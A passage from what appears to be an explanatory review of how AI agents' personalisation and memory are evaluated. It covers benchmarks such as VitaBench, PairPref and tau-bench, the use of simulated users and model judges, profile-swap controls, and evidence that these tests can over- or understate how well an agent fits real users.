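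A small language model writes these records from scratch for each request, and a larger model acts on them. In November, Lu and colleagues tested the system on *VitaBench 2.0* with two agents. The simulated user and judge were different from those Chen and colleagues used, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The table shows average success as a percentage.

| Information about the user | Qwen3.5 397B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
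|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Full history | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Retrieval | 28.6 | 22.5 |
| Mem0 (stored facts) | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Rewritten summary | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| HabitusMem | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| True preferences | 33.3 | 38.4 |

The first row confirms that these tasks depend on knowing the user, unlike many of the placement tasks in the household tests.

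HabitusMem beat the other memory methods, but its evidence, scope and status labels may not be the reason. Lu and colleagues trained a version without these labels, which averaged 32.5% with Qwen and 33.2% with DeepSeek. With DeepSeek, the difference from the full system was not statistically significant. With Qwen, the version without labels succeeded in all four runs on 17.3% of tasks, compared with 13.1% for the full system.

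A smaller test by Lu and colleagues separates writing a memory correctly from obeying it. They made up short histories on ten topics and changed one detail at a time. The memory writer recorded every withdrawn preference correctly, but Qwen respected the withdrawal in only one case out of ten, and DeepSeek in two. When the user had replaced one preference with another, both models answered correctly in nine cases out of ten. Perhaps a replacement is easier to follow because it gives the agent something to do, not just something to leave out.

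The same test included a case like Ana's fish, in which the user bought jasmine tea as a present for a sister. The agents nearly always recommended jasmine tea to the user later, and the test counted this as an error. But the user had said earlier in the history that they had got into jasmine tea themselves. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether agents can recognise a gift.

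*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports the same gap between having a fact and using it. In a pilot, agents given the correct fact failed to act on it 45% to 53% of the time, depending on the set-up. The paper also warns that an outdated memory, such as a customer's old address, leads an agent to act confidently but wrongly.

### Two preferences that are both current

Sometimes an apparent change in preference is a difference between contexts. Ana may be vegetarian at home and happy to eat fish by the sea, in which case neither preference is out of date. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that a memory kept in files helped agents follow a change over time but not distinguish between two contexts. In 26.9% of the context pairs it tested, the agent carried a setting from one context into the other. One user had asked the agent, in a personal conversation, to handle one task at a time. The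 memory recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models tested then applied it at work, where the user wanted something else.

Shah's SimGuide, introduced in August, stores preferences by context to prevent this. Each context, such as work or family, has its own block with ranked priorities, hard and soft constraints and a style of communication. A rule settles conflicts between the contexts that apply to a task. It first removes every plan that breaks a hard constraint in any of them, which leaves a set Π₀. It then takes the contexts in order of rank:

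Π_r = argmax_{ρ ∈ Π_{r−1}} U_r(ρ)

Here ρ is a plan, and U_r(ρ) is how well the plan satisfies the soft preferences of the context ranked r. The formula starts with the highest-ranked context and keeps only the plans that best satisfy its preferences, then does the same for each lower context with the plans that remain. The agent receives the ranking and an instruction to resolve conflicts by it, but doesn't compute the formula.

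Suppose Ben combines a client meeting with a visit to his mother, and work ranks first. Three plans break no hard constraint:

| Plan | Work | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 10 |

The rule keeps A and B based on their work scores, then chooses B based on the family scores. It never compares B with C, which would give up one point at work to gain four with his mother. Many people would choose C, so a strict ranking can misrepresent what the user wants even when the order of the contexts is right.

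Shah used SimBench's 47 tasks to compare several ways of giving an agent the same information. GPT-4o scored how well the plans satisfied the user's constraints, from 0 to 1.

| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.353 | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Retrieval of past decisions | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.810 |
| Separate contexts, no rule | 0.501 | 0.722 | 0.887 |
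| One merged profile, no rule | 0.605 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Separate contexts with the rule | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.954 |

The gain comes from the rule. Without it, separate contexts did worse than a single merged profile for all three models. Shah then gave the merged profile the same rule, and it scored 0.788 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.793 for separate contexts on the same day. With Claude, the merged profile scored slightly higher. Storing preferences by context therefore added no detectable benefit in this test once the agent had a rule for settling conflicts.

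A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often disagreed with GPT-4o about individual constraints but ranked the methods in the same order. The profiles were also tidy and never changed. An agent working from Ana's real orders would first have to discover that her preferences differ between home and the seaside, and one fish dinner would not be enough evidence of that.

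## What a high score does and does not show

Suppose an agent scores 90% on a benchmark for personal travel planning, and the company that made it announces that it fits plans to its users. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The preference on record is one that a real user would hold.
2. The score is high because the plans respect that preference.
3. Success in the test carries over to people.

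Any one of three problems can make a high score misleading. An agent can earn points for following a preference that no real user has, for a plan that would suit almost anyone, or for satisfying a simulated traveller who is easier to please than a real one.

### Preferences that a language model made up

In many of these benchmarks, a language model writes the user's profile, turns it into a history, writes the request and judges the plan. Suppose the model associates slow walkers with river cruises. It writes that Ana, who walks slowly, likes cruises, puts two of them in her past trips and later, as the judge, gives a higher score to a weekend that includes one. An agent built on a similar model might suggest the cruise without reading her history. Its high score would come from a stereotype the models share, but it would look as if the agent had understood Ana.

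*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users, and two ran studies with real end users. Seventeen used model judges, but only ten of those papers checked whether the judges were reliable.

Invented preferences are good enough for some purposes. If a profile lists the user as vegetarian and the agent books a steakhouse, the agent has failed, whether or not the user is real. The circularity is a bigger problem when the agent must infer a preference from behaviour, because the link between the two then comes from a language model.

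Invented users also have more clear-cut preferences than real people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets in which users choose the better of two texts. The last column shows how often individual users chose the same text as the majority.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Match with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic | 100% | 51–59% |
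| Personal-LLM | 8 synthetic | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalisation as the gap between how well one system can serve everyone and how consistent each user's own choices are. Synthetic users are perfectly consistent, while real people are probably no more than 90% consistent. If agreement with the majority is used to estimate how well one system can serve everyone, the room is 41 to 49 points on P-SOUPS and roughly 3 to 9 for the real users. Consistent with these estimates, the methods they tested gained most on P-SOUPS and little on Reddit TL;DR. However, the real users were judging summaries of Reddit posts, and people may well disagree more about holidays.

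Human review can remove the least plausible invented cases. For *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chat assistants use memory, annotators read all 500 cases and checked that each set of memories could plausibly belong to one person. But reviewers can't tell from a case how many people share a preference, or how much they would mind if a plan ignored it. Real data helps with that, though often only in part. *TripTailor* (Shen and colleagues), for example, uses real itineraries, but a model wrote the requests.

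A more direct fix is to show people their own profiles. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports and infers each user's interests from papers the user picks. In an offline test with synthetic users, 97.1% of the statements in profiles by Gemini 2.5 Pro were consistent with the papers they cited. Real users still found plenty to correct, because a profile can match the papers and still misdescribe the person. Some statements used the wrong terms for the user's field, and others generalized a habit from one paper to all the user's work.

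### Hiding the profile and swapping it

Even if the preference is real, a plan may satisfy it by luck. Suppose Ana's test checks for five things: a total under $600, a vegetarian dinner, at most two sights a day, no long walks and a free afternoon. Ben's test checks for a famous museum, a steak, a central hotel, at least four stops a day and a night out past midnight.

An agent that knows nothing about Ana or Ben plans a moderate weekend for $580. On Saturday, it schedules the Art Institute in the morning, a river cruise in the afternoon, dinner at a restaurant with a varied menu, and bed by ten in a central hotel. The plan passes four of Ana's checks and three of Ben's, so the agent scores 70% without fitting the plan to either user.

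Two controls can expose this. One withholds the user's profile or history, and the other swaps it for someone else's while still scoring the agent against the original user's checks. The table compares this agent with one that fits its plans perfectly when it has the right profile.

| Agent | Right profile | No profile | Swapped profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plan for everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
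| Fitted plans | 100% | 70% | 10% |

With the profiles swapped, Ana gets Ben's packed weekend, which passes none of her checks, and Ben gets Ana's quiet one, which passes only the museum check. The swap lowers the second agent's score by 90 points, but knowing the user added only 30. The rest of the drop comes from the harm that a wrong profile does.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in a simpler task. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was given six of a user's past articles and had to predict which category that user would choose for a news article. The test set had 323 users and 1,605 articles.

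| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in text | 78.4% |
| No history, after training without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| No history, after training with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random other person's lowered the score by 10 points, but that overstates how much the history helps. Hiding the history from a model trained with histories lowered the score by 4.8 points, and the fairest comparison, with a model that never had histories, showed a benefit of 2.3 points. Most of the drop after a random swap came from a change of subject. When the histories contained only the categories of past articles, the swap still produced 86% of the drop. When the replacement history used matched articles from other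 people, the difference was 0.9 points, which could be chance.

The model had also partly learned the specific users in its training data. For those users, it scored 3.2 points higher when given their own histories than when given a similar user's. For new users, the difference was only 0.65 points, which was inconclusive. A benchmark that trains and tests on the same users can therefore overstate how well an agent would serve a new one.

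Sorting news is very different from planning a weekend, but the lesson about designing swaps still applies. If a test replaces Ana's profile with that of a business traveller going to Tokyo, almost any agent's plan will change. A more precise test would change only one line of Ana's profile, so that she eats meat. Dinner may then change, but the museum and the afternoon rest should stay.

Researchers can also remove tasks that need no knowledge of the user. To filter out questions that common sense could answer, *PRIME* (2025) ran two small models on its question set without any user history. This matters because in the household tests, GPT-5.5 identified 82% of placement preferences without having watched the user.

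### Preferences applied where they don't belong

Ana asks her agent to book a birthday lunch for her father, who loves steak. She isn't going herself, but the agent remembers that she is vegetarian and books a vegetarian café. It has applied her preference to the wrong person, yet it would still pass both controls, because it doesn't book the café when the tester hides Ana's profile, and it books a steakhouse when given Ben's.

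*Over-personalisation* means giving a user's preference more influence on an answer than it should have. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts preferences by how much they should influence a given answer. For example, an agent should ignore a liking for blue when it suggests books. A liking for spicy food can support a choice of restaurant without deciding it. Vegetarianism should carry the most weight when the agent recommends a meal.

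Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested eight recent models on 1,227 pairs of situations: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Both halves of a pair have the same remembered preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. When the models chose among four prepared replies, the main score was

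Δ = use where it fits − use where it doesn't

An agent that always applies the preference scores 0 (100 − 100), and so does one that never applies it. Seven of the eight models scored between 51 and 65.

The models did far worse when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from prepared replies. They used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, depending on the model, but got both answers right in only 3.6% to 18.3%. In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee but has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

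The test counts that advice as a failure, though someone that particular about coffee might agree with it. Lu and colleagues also left out pairs in which an answer hedged, for example by suggesting one thing if the user is alone and another in company. Many people would find that reply useful. The success rates are therefore probably too low, but a few debatable cases can't explain how common it is to use the preference in both situations.

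A memory system that scores higher on recall can also be more intrusive. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, from Qwen3 8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,700 questions designed to draw out irrelevant personal details, flattery or repetition. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without it. That comparison is a little unfair, since an agent that knows nothing about the user can hardly bring up irrelevant facts about them. But memory systems also differed from each other. With GPT-4o mini, a system called MEMOS scored 77.9 on a test of recall, against 48.7 for simple retrieval. On *OP-Bench* the order reversed, with 41.9 for MEMOS and 56.0 for retrieval.

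*PersistBench* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the median model, memories from one part of a user's life wrongly influenced answers about another in 53% of cases. When a neutral answer would have gone against the user's recorded beliefs or identity, the median failure rate was 97%. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that make models fail, so these are not everyday rates. They also included 100 cases where the memory is needed, so that a model can't score well by ignoring all memories. This matters because, according to *BenchPreS* (2026), current models tend to raise or lower their use of preferences in all contexts at once.

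These tests cover conversation, and *PersistBench* expressly excludes tool use and planning. Agents may do no better at those tasks. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that preferences about what an agent does were harder to select correctly than preferences about how its reply reads. Mistakes in what an agent does are also more serious, since Ana can ignore an odd remark about vegetables but has to cancel a lunch.

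Someone still has to decide where a preference should apply. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) leaves this to users by collecting their judgements of replies that use their memories in different ways.

### Simulated users and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customer in τ-bench, a well-known test in which the customer is normally simulated. The test has 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The agent, GPT-5.2, served 451 people and 31 simulated users on the same tasks. Each person played a customer from written instructions.

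The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages. Simulated customers also complained less and gave more details at once, so an agent serving them has less need to ask questions, which is one of the skills that a test of personal fit is supposed to measure. Benchmarks can also make simulated users harder to serve than people, as UserBench may do by having its users reveal one preference at a time.

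Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always did. The agent's success rate with simulated users therefore averaged 50%, compared with 45.2% with users in the United States.

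The averages are close, but the errors at individual levels are larger and go in both directions, with a typical gap of 15.1 points. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0% of Americans. Some of this gap comes from how the tasks were grouped. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the "impossible" group would have looked easier on a second try with any user. With only three tasks per level, the size of the errors is uncertain.

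An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the customer, and the effect can be as large as a difference between two agents that would normally count as progress. On the full set of shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Model judges and the users themselves

In two studies, model judges usually agreed with human annotators. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of nine annotators about which of two replies suited a profile better in 90.14% of cases. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators preferred the same reply in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs.

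But those annotators were outsiders who, like the judge, worked from a written profile or a personal scoring guide. Their agreement with the judge shows that a model can apply such a description about as well as a person can. It does not show whether the description captures what the user wants.

Judges do worse when their scores are compared with the users' own opinions. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers for 90 minutes each while they used MyScholarQA with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the offline scores had missed, such as tailored suggestions that were too narrow or strayed from the question.

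The researchers then asked four model judges to predict which outputs a user had disliked. None did significantly better than a judge that always answered "liked", which would be right two-thirds of the time because the test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one. Similarly, in their earlier results, a model judge preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time, while five people in a pilot study liked the two kinds about equally. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or trained judges might do better.

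*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared an LLM judge's assessments with those of 47 listeners. The judge was given profiles generated from their listening. It rated 17% of the episodes as a match for the listener's tastes when the listener did not. A judge that made the same error on plans for a weekend in Chicago would approve some outings that Ana would rather skip.

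### People who used the plans

Few studies test personalized plans with the people they are made for. *Roamify* (2025), which presents a browser extension for planning trips, showed interviewees one itinerary that took their interests into account and one that didn't, and 75% chose the personalized one. This is encouraging, but the interviewees judged the itineraries on a screen, without having taken either trip.

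People can choose a plan that helps them less than the alternative, as Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) show in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people step-by-step plans for solving 300 maths and trivia questions. People first said which of two plans they thought would help more, then worked through one of the two, chosen at random. Over 4,388 attempts, the researchers recorded whether they got the answer and how fast.

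The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan slightly more often, at 58.7% and 56.3%. Individuals also did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, so differences in taste between people don't explain the result. People tended to prefer short plans, and some flaws showed up only when they tried a step and the search tool returned the wrong page.

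A holiday plan has no correct answer, and liking the plan is part of enjoying the trip, so Ana's preferences should predict how her weekend goes better than that. She could still choose the itinerary with three sights and find by mid-afternoon that she can't stay on her feet.

### Users whom the average hides

If nine of a benchmark's ten users are like Ben and one is like Ana, an agent that plans Ben's weekend for everyone could score 90%. One synthetic user in Personal-LLM is in Ana's position and agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that a single model trained on everyone's choices failed this user. Training a separate model for each user worked, but the method with the best average score only partly prevented this failure.

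An agent's success rate can also differ between groups of real users. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated users also matched AAVE speakers less closely, so a benchmark that relied on them would have done little to reveal the gap.

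An agent's score for fit can rise while its performance gets worse in ways the score doesn't measure. When Dong, Hu and colleagues trained reward models, which score replies, on individual users' preferences, the models' performance on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The losses appeared with the two synthetic datasets but hardly at all with the real users, whose preferences gave the training less to change. Evaluators should therefore also repeat general tests, such as those for safety and reasoning, after an agent learns a user's preferences.

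### What each way of scoring can detect

| Scored by | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether the agent found the known preferred option | Other plans the user would like as much |
| Rules | Broken limits on price, diet, times or number of stops | Anything without a rule, such as hours on one's feet |
| Model judge | Whether a whole plan matches a written profile | Mistakes and gaps in the profile |
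| Simulated user | Whether the agent asks, listens and revises | Impatience, curt replies and real changes of mind |
| The actual user | Whether the plan suits this person | Faults and better options the user never sees |

A test with an exact answer can also measure the wrong skill. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) covered 16 systems and, like IBA-Bench, found a gap between knowing a preference and acting on it.

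People sometimes disagree with an automatic check about whether an agent did the job. τ-bench checks whether the final state of a database matches the expected one. Of the runs that failed this check, people rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as partly or wholly unsuccessful. The check may have rejected a solution that suited the customer, or the customer may have overlooked a wrong booking. The check is still needed when people rate the runs, because customers can't object to a double charge they haven't noticed.

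Because simulated users are cheap, Zhou and colleagues recommend using them to compare many agents on many tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. To test whether a plan fits the user, those people should use trips they want to take themselves. Someone playing a customer from a script can report that the agent was slow or confusing, but can't judge whether it planned a trip that suits their own needs.
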